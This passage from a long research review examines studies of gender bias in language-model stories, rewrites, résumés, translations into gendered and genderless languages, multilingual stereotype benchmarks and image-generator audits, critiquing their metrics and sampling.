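| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
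| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 75% |

People also favoured male animals, by three to one, but the models favoured them by about nineteen to one. Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but that figure compares people's river stories with the models' stories from all four settings. In river stories alone, the models were about five times less likely to create a female animal, and they also wrote fewer masculine characters than people did (31.6% against 39.9%).

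The survey participants were volunteers who read *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. They came through social media and email and had a chance to win merchandise. A cover story about a study from the 1980s kept them from guessing that the survey was about gender, but they may still differ from the general public and from people who write children's books. This makes the size of the gap between models and people less certain, though it doesn't change the finding that the models' own split is lopsided.

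### Whether neutral wording erases women

Finkley and colleagues argue that "neutrality bites", meaning that avoiding gender for the sake of fairness may erase female characters. The river stories allow a rough test. People gave a gender to 53.3% of their animals and made a quarter of those female, or 13.4% of all their animals. The models gave a gender to only 34.4%. If they had also made a quarter of those female, 8.6% of all their animals would have been female, but only 2.8% were. By this estimate, neutral wording accounts for the fall from 13.4% to 8.6%, and the models' greater tendency to make gendered animals male accounts for the larger fall to 2.8%.

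This calculation assumes that neutral wording replaces male and female characters equally, which may be wrong. People made cats female more often than any other animal, and in the river stories the models left 88.6% of their cats without a gender, compared with 52.7% for people. Some of those cats might otherwise have been female, in which case neutral wording replaced more female characters than the calculation assumes.

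The six models offer little support for the argument that neutrality erases female characters. If it did, the most neutral models should have the fewest. OLMo 3 was the most neutral but had the second-highest share of female characters, and its split among gendered animals was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral but still wrote almost no female animals. Mistral does fit the argument, as it was highly neutral and wrote only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all cats.

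The argument that neutral wording is a poor remedy is stronger than the argument that it causes the problem. A model that writes "it" more often will produce fewer male bears but no more female ones. An audit that counts neutral characters as fair would also give Mistral a good score. Finkley and colleagues recommend training models to spread genders more evenly across characters while leaving some neutral. They did not test how readers picture a bear called "it". If children assume such a bear is male, neutral wording would not even reduce the imbalance they see.

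Finkley and colleagues also suspect that developers taught the models to be neutral during post-training. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis and notes that outsiders can't inspect most of these models. Some results count against the hypothesis. In river stories, the models left 98.7% of birds without a gender but only 35.9% of dogs, and people were more neutral about dogs than the models were. A general rule against assigning gender would probably not produce such a large difference between the two animals. People also used neutral wording most often for birds, so the models may be following English usage. GPT-5.1 was also much less neutral than the older GPT-4o. Running the animal prompt on each published stage of OLMo 3 would test the hypothesis directly.

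GPT-4o favoured women in the job stories but almost never wrote about female animals. Developers may have corrected the bias only for human workers, or the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. Chen and colleagues asked for the character's full name, which makes it hard to avoid gender, while the animal prompt let the model write "the bear" throughout. Finkley and colleagues did not run their prompt with human characters, so their study cannot separate the effect of the animal from the effect of the wording.

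### Gender added or changed in a rewrite

People often ask a chatbot to make a message funnier or more formal. When the original text doesn't mention gender, the model can either keep it out or add it. For *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 short English texts about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship. The texts used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun at all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each text in a journalistic style and in a humorous style.

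The researchers let the models keep the original pronouns, leave them out or use "they". They counted both misgendering, which changes a person's stated gender, and gendering, which adds a gender the text did not give, as errors. When the text said "he" or "she", the models made errors in under 5% of cases. When it said "they" or used no pronoun, the models often added a gender based on stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she".

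The models also sometimes gave the writer a gender that the original text hadn't specified. One writer described straying into a national park while hunting, and GPT-4o's news version said the hunter "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden. In another text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", which the rewrite changed to "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman.

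Error rates were highest for titles and family terms, but the scoring of these cases is debatable. One text referred to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she". Kotek and colleagues count this as misgendering, although "Mrs." strongly suggests a woman. Texts with a neutral noun and no pronoun are a clearer test. The study also used only two models, both now old, and two prompts. Kotek writes in a blog post that more models or prompts would probably not change the results.

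In a few rewrites, the models removed gender. They replaced "he" with neutral wording for a male florist and a male hairdresser, but Kotek and colleagues found no case where the models did this for someone whose gender matched the job's stereotype. This is some of the most direct evidence for the worry that neutral wording hides the gender of people who don't fit the stereotype, though the pattern would need to appear in a larger sample to confirm it.

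### More women, described differently

Mickel and colleagues compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 described women and men. They sorted the biographies and personas from their open prompts by gender, using pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." They kept generating until they had at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They also generated texts from prompts that asked for a woman or a man.

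For each set of texts, they listed the words that distinguished it statistically from the set about the other gender. They removed the pronouns and converted each remaining word into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. They could then measure how far one list of words is from another:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ_{c∈C} min_{t∈T} d(c, t)

For every word *c* in list *C*, the formula finds the closest word *t* in list *T*, and then averages those distances. The bias score compares two such distances:

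Δ(S) = CH(S, W) − CH(S, M)

*S* is a word list from the open prompts, *W* is from prompts that asked for a woman, and *M* is from prompts that asked for a man. A negative score means the wording is closer to *W* than to *M*. For example, when given open prompts about engineers, GPT-4o mini used words like "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men.

The scores for women and men differed in the expected direction for every occupation and model tested. For example, when the prompt left a doctor's gender open and the model wrote about a woman, its description was more like the ones it would produce if asked for a female doctor. The differences were larger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o mini wrote about more women. The study excluded jobs in which women or men made up less than 10% of the texts, so its results don't cover the most one-sided jobs.

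It is harder to establish whether these differences harm women. Words such as "awards", "prestigious", "inspire" and "advocate" were more common in texts about women. Mickel and colleagues consider this pattern harmful because praising individuals as inspiring can suggest that success depends only on effort, and describing women as advocates can make them seem responsible for fixing inequality. But an agency classifier would probably label a sentence about prestigious awards as agentic, which is the opposite of the pattern in the reference letters. The study also reports that 89.7% of its word clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender, but this figure was bound to be high because the clusters contained only words already chosen for differing between genders.

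### Age as a yardstick

It is hard to check a stereotype about how warm or inspiring female engineers are, because there are no records of those traits. Age is easier to check because governments publish the ages of workers. If a model describes women as younger than men in the same jobs, researchers can check whether the real workforce shows such a gap.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) used this yardstick on nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every collection. Human coders or software estimated many of the ages, and their estimates could reflect the same stereotype. For celebrities, the researchers could instead calculate the true age from the date of birth and the date of the photograph. Women were on average 6.5 years younger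 than men in the IMDb pictures, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

The film industry may prefer younger women, so data on celebrities are weak evidence about ordinary jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore matched 867 categories of people in Google Images to occupations in US census data, which show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In the service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. The comparison covers only five broad industries, because the census data do not give age by gender for each occupation. It can therefore show that the overall pattern is distorted, but not that pictures of female surgeons, for example, are too young.

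The same gap appears in text. In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The age gap remained when the prompt supplied no name. In about 2,500 further résumés, the model chose the applicant's gender itself, and the women were 1.3 years younger than the men.

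GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. The effect was small, about 0.04 points for each year of age, so a gap of 1.6 years would change a score by less than a tenth of a point. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. The age gap is a convincing measure of how the model portrays women, but these scores alone would rarely decide who gets a job.

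Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 people from a nationally representative US panel. Some participants, chosen at random, searched Google Images for occupations and uploaded a picture of each, while the rest searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in the occupations. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

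The 5.46-year figure probably overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose their own. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may choose a picture of one. Age estimates were 1.75 years lower when participants uploaded a picture of a woman, and 0.64 years higher when they uploaded one of a man, than in the group that saw no pictures of occupations. The most cautious analysis accounts for what people already believed. The comparison group guessed that workers in jobs they saw as female were 2.15 years younger, and this gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that searched for occupations. The pictures came from ordinary search results, so the experiment does not show whether AI-written résumés or stories would have the same effect.

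## Gender bias tests in translation and in languages other than English

Almost every text in the experiments so far was in English, where gender bias is unusually easy to measure. English nouns and adjectives rarely show gender, so a researcher can swap "he" for "she" without changing the rest of the sentence, and count pronouns in the output. The same swap changes several words in German or Spanish, and it isn't possible in Finnish or Turkish because their pronouns don't show gender.

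### How languages mark gender

| Language | About a woman | About a man | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | She is a good teacher | He is a good teacher | Pronoun |
| German | Sie ist eine gute Lehrerin | Er ist ein guter Lehrer | Pronoun, article, adjective, noun |
| Spanish | Es una buena profesora | Es un buen profesor | Article, adjective, noun |
| Finnish | Hän on hyvä opettaja | Hän on hyvä opettaja | Nothing |

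German and Spanish have grammatical gender. Every noun belongs to a class, such as masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives change to match it. For objects the class is mostly arbitrary (a table is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish), but for people it usually follows the person's gender, so most job titles come in two forms. Finnish, Turkish and Basque have no grammatical gender and use the same pronouns for women and men, though names and words such as "aunt" can still show gender.

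German speakers have traditionally used the masculine form for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. Because of this usage, called the generic masculine, "die Lehrer" can mean male teachers or teachers in general. Schmidt and Hess (2026), in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, cite research showing that readers tend to interpret generic masculine forms as male. Writers who want to avoid these forms can use a neutral noun ("Lehrkraft"), name both forms ("Lehrerinnen und Lehrer") or add a symbol ("Lehrer:innen").

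Counting pronouns works in English but not in Spanish, German, Finnish or Turkish. In Spanish, the count misses most sentences because speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun. In German, it includes pronouns that don't show a person's gender, since "er" can also refer to a table or to a teacher of unknown gender, and "sie" can mean "she" or "they". In Finnish and Turkish, pronouns don't mark gender.

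Word lists have similar problems. If a researcher translates a list of agentic adjectives into Spanish and includes only masculine forms such as "competitivo", the list will find agentic wording mainly in texts about men, even if the model described women with the same adjectives. Finnish adjectives don't vary by gender, but they take many case endings that a simple list would miss.

Job titles can also distort a test by revealing gender. In *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, Biesialska, Solans and colleagues (2024) tried a score developed for English that measures how strongly a model associates a job with "he" or "she". In Spanish, the scores for mostly female, mostly male and balanced jobs overlapped because the endings of the job titles already indicated gender. German and Polish showed the same problem. The team replaced job titles with economic sectors,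 as in "she works in the fishing sector". The models were from the older BERT family, but the problem would affect any model.

### Translation tests

Translation tests use differences in how languages mark gender. A system that translates a Basque sentence about a receptionist into Spanish has to choose a gender, and its choices over many sentences can show gender bias.

The best-known test, WinoMT, dates from 2019 and uses English sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation uses "la doctora", and "el doctor" is an error. Software finds the job title in the translation and checks its grammatical gender.

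This design fails in Basque, where the pronoun doesn't show whether the doctor is a woman. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) adapts WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences that don't specify gender. It runs them through 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, and compares the gender of the job titles in the Spanish and French translations with employment figures for the Basque Country.

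Every system favoured masculine forms in both languages. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine. To measure the skew in each job, Murillo and colleagues used this score:

masculine bias = (masculine share in translations ÷ men's share of the workforce) − 1

Zero means that the translations match the workforce, and 1 means that masculine forms are twice as common as expected. In Spanish, housekeepers scored 23.4 and tailors 12.4, which makes the result for housekeepers look much worse. But the score divides by men's share of the job, which is only 3.5% for housekeepers and 7.3% for tailors. Converted back, the systems made roughly 85% of housekeepers and 98% of tailors masculine. (The published score for cashiers converts to slightly more than 100%, so these shares are approximate.)

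The translations still reflected some gender differences between jobs. The correlation between the gender given to a job in the Spanish translations and the job's gender makeup in the Basque workforce was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Whether GPT-5's higher correlation is better depends on the goal, because a system that matched the workforce exactly would translate nearly every housekeeper as a woman.

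It is also unclear how much of the masculine preference is bias and how much is grammar. A human translator who didn't know a receptionist's gender might also use the masculine form, and Murillo and colleagues compared the systems with the workforce, not with human translators. Translating in the other direction, from Spanish or English into Basque, produced mostly small and non-significant differences in quality between sentences about women and men.

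*ConGA* (2026) also finds a male default in language models' translations from English into Italian. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measures the gender a system assumes by default, and finds that post-training weakens the masculine assumption and helps models use gender clues in the context. It also finds that the newer type of model used in chatbots was not generally better at handling gender than older types built for translation.

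### Gender-neutral translation

If the source doesn't state a person's gender, a translator can often leave it out too. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, using European Parliament text translated from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Each language had 1,500 sentences, only half of which stated someone's gender. The usual Italian translation of "pensioners" is the masculine "i pensionati", while a neutral one is "le persone in pensione" (people in retirement). "Persone" is grammatically feminine but refers to people of any gender, so software that checks only word endings would score it wrongly.

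The researchers asked five open models to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The labels were mostly right, but the translations often didn't follow them. After labelling a sentence neutral, many models used a gendered form more than half the time. Larger models did better, and more detailed instructions helped, though no model was reliable in all four languages.

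The team then examined which parts of the prompt influenced the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B. The model seemed to label a sentence gendered when it contained a word like "he" or "her", and neutral otherwise. The label had about the same influence on translations whether they came out gendered or neutral. This helps explain why a model can correctly label a sentence neutral and still produce "i pensionati".

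Gender-neutral translations are hard to score because a sentence can have many good ones. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentence, all three wrote the same thing only 9–15% of the time, depending on the language. Savoldi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations.

### The cost of correcting translations

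In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured the time it takes to fix wrong gender in a translation. They had 88 people, mostly professional translators, correct Google Translate's translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Together, the participants produced two versions of each set of 250 sentences, one about women and one about men. Nobody corrected the same sentence for both genders, so they could not save time by remembering it.

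| Text and participants | Feminine version | Masculine version | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 36% |
| Italian, speaker's gender not stated | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 76% |
| Italian, biographies with gender not stated | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 178% |
| Spanish, same type of biographies | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 81% |
| German, same type of biographies | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 334% |
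| Italian, same type of biographies, school students | 2 h 08 min | 29 min | 330% |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long and needed about three times as much editing. The gap was smallest when the English text stated the gender, but it did not disappear. A woman translating her own CV would therefore have more to correct than a man would. These figures come from sentences chosen because they require a gendered translation, so the gap would be smaller in a document that rarely mentions people.

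The researchers also estimated the cost of the extra work. For 5,629 words of English translated into Italian, a price based on the amount of editing came to €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones, a difference of 14%. This estimate depends heavily on the price list, which charges a higher rate once edits pass a threshold of 10. The feminine versions averaged 10.92, so slightly fewer edits would have removed the difference. If the client pays by the word, the price is the same for both, and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

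Automatic scores predicted this effort poorly. The usual method scores a translation against a feminine and a masculine reference and takes the difference. That difference correlated at only −0.19 with the extra editing and −0.18 with the extra time, where a negative correlation is expected because higher scores mean better translations. A developer could therefore improve a system's bias score without saving women much work. The experiment used only Google Translate, and this report has no comparable timings for newer language models. Murillo and colleagues' results suggest, however, that users of those models still have many masculine forms to correct.

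### Neutral wording in German answers

Chatbots also have to choose between gendered forms when they write directly in German. Schmidt and Hess tested this with 50 situations, such as describing someone's working day. Each had a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version, making 150 prompts. A small model, Mistral 7B, answered them, and Llama 3.3 70B classified each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed, which included paired forms and forms with a symbol.

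Schmidt and Hess then told the model to avoid the generic masculine and prefer neutral nouns such as "Studierende" (students). They added this instruction as a system prompt, which applies to every request.

| Measure | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with neutral or inclusive wording | 12% | 42% |
| Answers matching the gender form in the prompt | 47% | 24% |

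A single instruction more than tripled the share of neutral or inclusive answers, although most answers still used gendered forms. The fall in matching is partly due to the test's design. Two-thirds of the prompts specify a gender, so a model that always wrote neutrally would match only a third of them. An answer with "Lehrer:innen" can also count as inclusive on one measure and as a mismatch on the other, even when the prompt was neutral.

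It would be more useful to report the results separately for each type of prompt. The overall scores don't show how often "Lehrkraft", a gender-neutral word for teacher, replaced the generic masculine, as the instruction intended, and how often it replaced "Lehrerin", a female teacher. In the second case, the answer leaves out that the user asked about a woman.

The reliability check also shows only that the judge is consistent, not that it is correct. When Schmidt and Hess repeated the classification, 99% of the labels stayed the same. They checked the results by hand for plausibility but did not report a rate of agreement with human annotators. The trial is best read as evidence that a system prompt can change German wording, but its percentages may not hold for larger models.

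### The same request in several languages

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared three models that are now old, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one test, a model picked ten words from a list to describe a woman or a man in a given job. The researchers divided the rate at which it picked each word for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In most languages, the ratio was above 1 for communal words and below 1 for words for outstanding ability.

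The French and Spanish lists had to include the masculine and feminine forms of each adjective. Ding and colleagues excluded both languages from another test, in which ChatGPT filled in "he" or "she" before a description, because the adjective's form already showed the gender. They reported results only for English, Chinese and Japanese.

They also asked for two-line dialogues between women, between men, and between a woman and a man. Volunteers then sorted the dialogues by topic. This test needs no pronouns or word lists. The table shows the share of GPT-4's dialogues that were about appearance or careers.

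| Language | Appearance, two women | Appearance, two men | Career, two women | Career, two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8% | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| French | 8% | 0% | 22% | 32% |
| Spanish | 6% | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| Chinese | 46% | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Japanese | 52% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Korean | 40% | 0% | 12% | 16% |

Women talked about appearance far more often in the three East Asian languages, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. An audit in English alone would have missed it. The reason is less clear, because complimenting someone's looks may be a more common way to open a conversation in some languages, and a two-line conversation has room for little else.

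Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, ran a much larger test with 23 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about a character, such as their job, income or religion, and the model invented the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

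Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) ÷ P(b)

In a made-up example where women are 30% of all characters but 75% of administrative workers, the lift is 75 / 30 = 2.5. The team kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful those associations were.

Every model produced harmful associations. Administrative support work was linked to women in all ten languages, but about half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. This figure may overstate how local the stereotypes are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fixed fact in each language, so an association could pass the significance test in Hindi and narrowly miss it in Arabic by chance. The British raters may also have missed harms that Hindi or Arabic speakers would notice.

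### Stereotypes written for another country

Translating an English test takes less work than writing a new one, but the translation keeps the stereotypes in the original sentences. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extended a set of English sentences about 16 gender stereotypes to 29 other European languages. In languages with grammatical gender, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence such as "I am emotional". For sentences that don't show gender, it added "he said" or "she said", or "the man said" or "the woman said" where the pronouns don't show gender either.

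Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across 24 models. The strongest stereotypes associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength, toughness, professionalism and leadership. Larger models generally had stronger stereotypes, and instruction tuning did not reliably weaken them. But a test that uses the same 16 stereotypes everywhere would miss a stereotype that exists only in one country, such as Finland. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their list may reflect English-speaking norms.

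Local experts can check whether a stereotype exists in their region. SHADES, a collection published by Mitchell and colleagues in 2025, contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages, with people's judgments of where each applies. Its sentences are hard to turn into paired tests. In "Working women can't be good mothers", for example, changing "women" to "men" also requires changing "mothers". *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) discarded such sentences and those with unsuitable word order, leaving 194 in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese. The remaining tests therefore cover different stereotypes in each language.

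Another approach is to collect stereotypes locally from the start. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) had language models propose stereotypes and people in 23 regions check them, which produced more than 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages. Local collection makes the test more relevant to each place but makes results harder to compare between places.

Language coverage remains uneven. *EuroGEST* is limited to Europe, and *StereoTales* includes Hindi and Arabic but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites a survey that found that most evaluations concentrated on a few languages and that debiasing experiments outside English were even rarer.

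### Whether scores can be compared

Translating a test well doesn't by itself make scores comparable across languages. Rowe and colleagues could not compare raw masculine rates because models default to masculine forms in some languages, where these forms are more common and often shorter. Instead, they divided the average masculine rate for stereotypically male sentences by the average for stereotypically female ones. For example, invented rates of 0.60 and 0.50 in one language and 0.72 and 0.60 in another both give a ratio of 1.2, although the second language has a stronger masculine default.

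Models generally scored as more stereotyped in languages they officially supported, so even with this ratio, a low score in a poorly supported language may mean that the model understands the sentences badly.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the comparison directly with ten open models and 362 English items about various stereotypes, which Google Translate put into seven languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. Kumar scored a model's preference as follows:

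SS = e^ℓ(s⁺) ÷ (e^ℓ(s⁺) + e^ℓ(s⁻))

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, *s*⁺ is the stereotyped continuation and *s*⁻ is the other one. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Translation made the two continuations identical in 14 Swahili and 13 Spanish items, mostly because the pronoun no longer showed gender, so those items could not measure a preference.

Every model scored higher in English than in any other language tested. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, but this difference does not by itself show that the models are fairer in Hindi. To measure how much rewording alone changes scores, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. This typically changed a model's average by 0.008. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than that, but the drop in Spanish was not.

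The larger drops still don't show less bias, because strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to about 0.5. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on each of two items in English, and 0.8 and 0.2 in Hindi. Its average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 even though its preferences are stronger. Kumar found signs of a similar pattern. Individual scores in the other languages were as far from neutral as in English, but an item's English score only weakly predicted its translated score, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English.

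Bad translations explain only part of this, since the faithful ones showed nearly the same drop. Random error is also unlikely to explain it in Hindi and Spanish, where rewording a translated item left its score much the same (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). The models seem to have stable preferences in these languages that differ from their English ones. Kumar's models were small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the test had too few items to settle the smaller gaps. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 between a model's scores in two languages would take about 850 items per language, more than twice as many as the test had.

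## Audits that count who appears in generated images

Auditors measure an image model's defaults by giving it the same prompt many times, labeling the people in the resulting images and comparing the totals with a reference distribution.

### How an audit works

Auditors start with prompts that don't mention gender or race, such as "a photo of a nurse". Small changes in wording can change the result, so careful audits use several versions of each prompt. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion, an open image model, produced mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

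The auditors then generate many images from each prompt, often 100 or more per occupation, because small samples give unreliable shares.

Next, people or software label each face. DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, labels every face "man" or "woman" and assigns it to one of several racial categories. Auditors can classify skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. It has six types and separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten steps.

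Software can also measure skin colour directly. It masks out the eyes and lips, averages the colour of the remaining skin and reports its lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Lighting affects this number, so a warm lamp or a shadow can lower it for the same face.

### Turning labels into scores

The simplest score is a group's share of the images:

share = images showing the group ÷ all images

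Suppose 80 of 100 pictures show men and 20 show women, in an occupation where 70% of workers are men (an invented figure). Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, subtract women's share of the workforce from their share of the images:

amplification gap = women's share of images − women's share of the workforce

Here the gap is 20 − 30 = −10 percentage points, so the pictures show too few women. Seshadri and colleagues use a different formula, which measures whether the images are more lopsided than the comparison data:

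A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the comparison data. In the example, the score *A* is 30 − 20 = 10 points. A positive score means the images exaggerate an imbalance.

Entropy measures variety and needs no comparison data:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ k

Here *pᵢ* is the share of group *i*, and *k* is the number of groups. The score is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups are equally common. An 80/20 split scores 0.72. The next table shows how the three scores can conflict.

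| Images | Workforce | Amplification gap | A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% men | 70% men | −10 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 80% women | 70% men | +50 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 80% men | 80% women | −60 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 50% men | 70% men | +20 | −20 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the model turns a female-dominated job into a male-dominated one, yet *A* is zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore exclude such reversals from their averages. Only the amplification gap shows which gender the model over-represents.

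### Audits of the first popular systems

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with an early version of Stable Diffusion. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the software developers as white, whereas 56% of US developers identified as white. It labelled every flight attendant as female, although women were only a slight majority of the real workforce.

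*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) examined images of 146 professions generated by three systems. Another model captioned the images, and the researchers counted words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions. Among captions that mentioned gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women made up 47% of workers in these professions on average.

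The gaps behind these averages varied by profession. In the fifth of professions with the most women, Stable Diffusion 1.4's images came close to matching the share of women in the workforce. In more balanced professions, women were 47.1% of workers, but only 32.2% of its images resembled those the systems drew when asked for women. For DALL-E 2, the figure was 6%.

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 136 prompts, then measured how similar the images for different prompts were. On a scale where 1 is most similar, images of "a person" scored 0.64 against images of a man, 0.59 against images of a woman and 0.41 against images of a person of nonbinary gender. They scored 0.71 against images of a person from Europe, but 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia.

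The comparison is better evidence of a Western default than of a male one, because the scores differ much more between continents than between women and men. The scores also measure similarity rather than proportion, so 0.64 and 0.59 don't show how many of the 50 people looked like men.

### Commercial systems since 2025

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with four prompts that asked for a photorealistic person and gave no other details. Each system produced 400 images per prompt. The table shows the share that DeepFace labelled as men.

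| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Google's system favoured women by default, whereas researchers in 2023 usually found a default towards men. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 still favoured men, but using the word "someone" in the prompt reversed this. An audit of GPT Image 1.5 that used only one of these prompts could therefore have reported a bias towards either men or women, depending on the prompt it chose.

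GPT and Gemini both still defaulted to white faces. DeepFace labelled 96.9% of GPT's faces and 95.9% of Gemini's as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black or Asian.

Results for occupations are more mixed. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions. In stereotypically male jobs, the share of men in the images was about 12 percentage points higher than in labour statistics, while in stereotypically female jobs the share of women was close to the real figure. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that models almost always exaggerated the imbalance in male-majority jobs. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), mainly a study of culture, also found that the athletes in generated images were mostly men and the nurses mostly women.

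Some systems are much more balanced than others. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared DALL-E 3 with Ideogram, a commercial image generator, using Finnish occupational statistics. In gender-balanced jobs, women appeared in 48.4% of Ideogram's images and 3.2% of DALL-E 3's. Even in jobs where more than 90% of workers are women, DALL-E 3 drew women less than half the time. Midjourney, another commercial system, showed a woman for only 11 of the 67 occupations it drew in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated images.

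But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL-E favoured women in stereotypically male professions. The two studies used different prompts and occupations, and OpenAI's prompt revision may have changed between them. Studies of open models disagree in similar ways. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight such models, rates SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, as fairly balanced by sex but weak on racial diversity, whereas Gupta and Brown found that 81% of the workers in SDXL's images were men.

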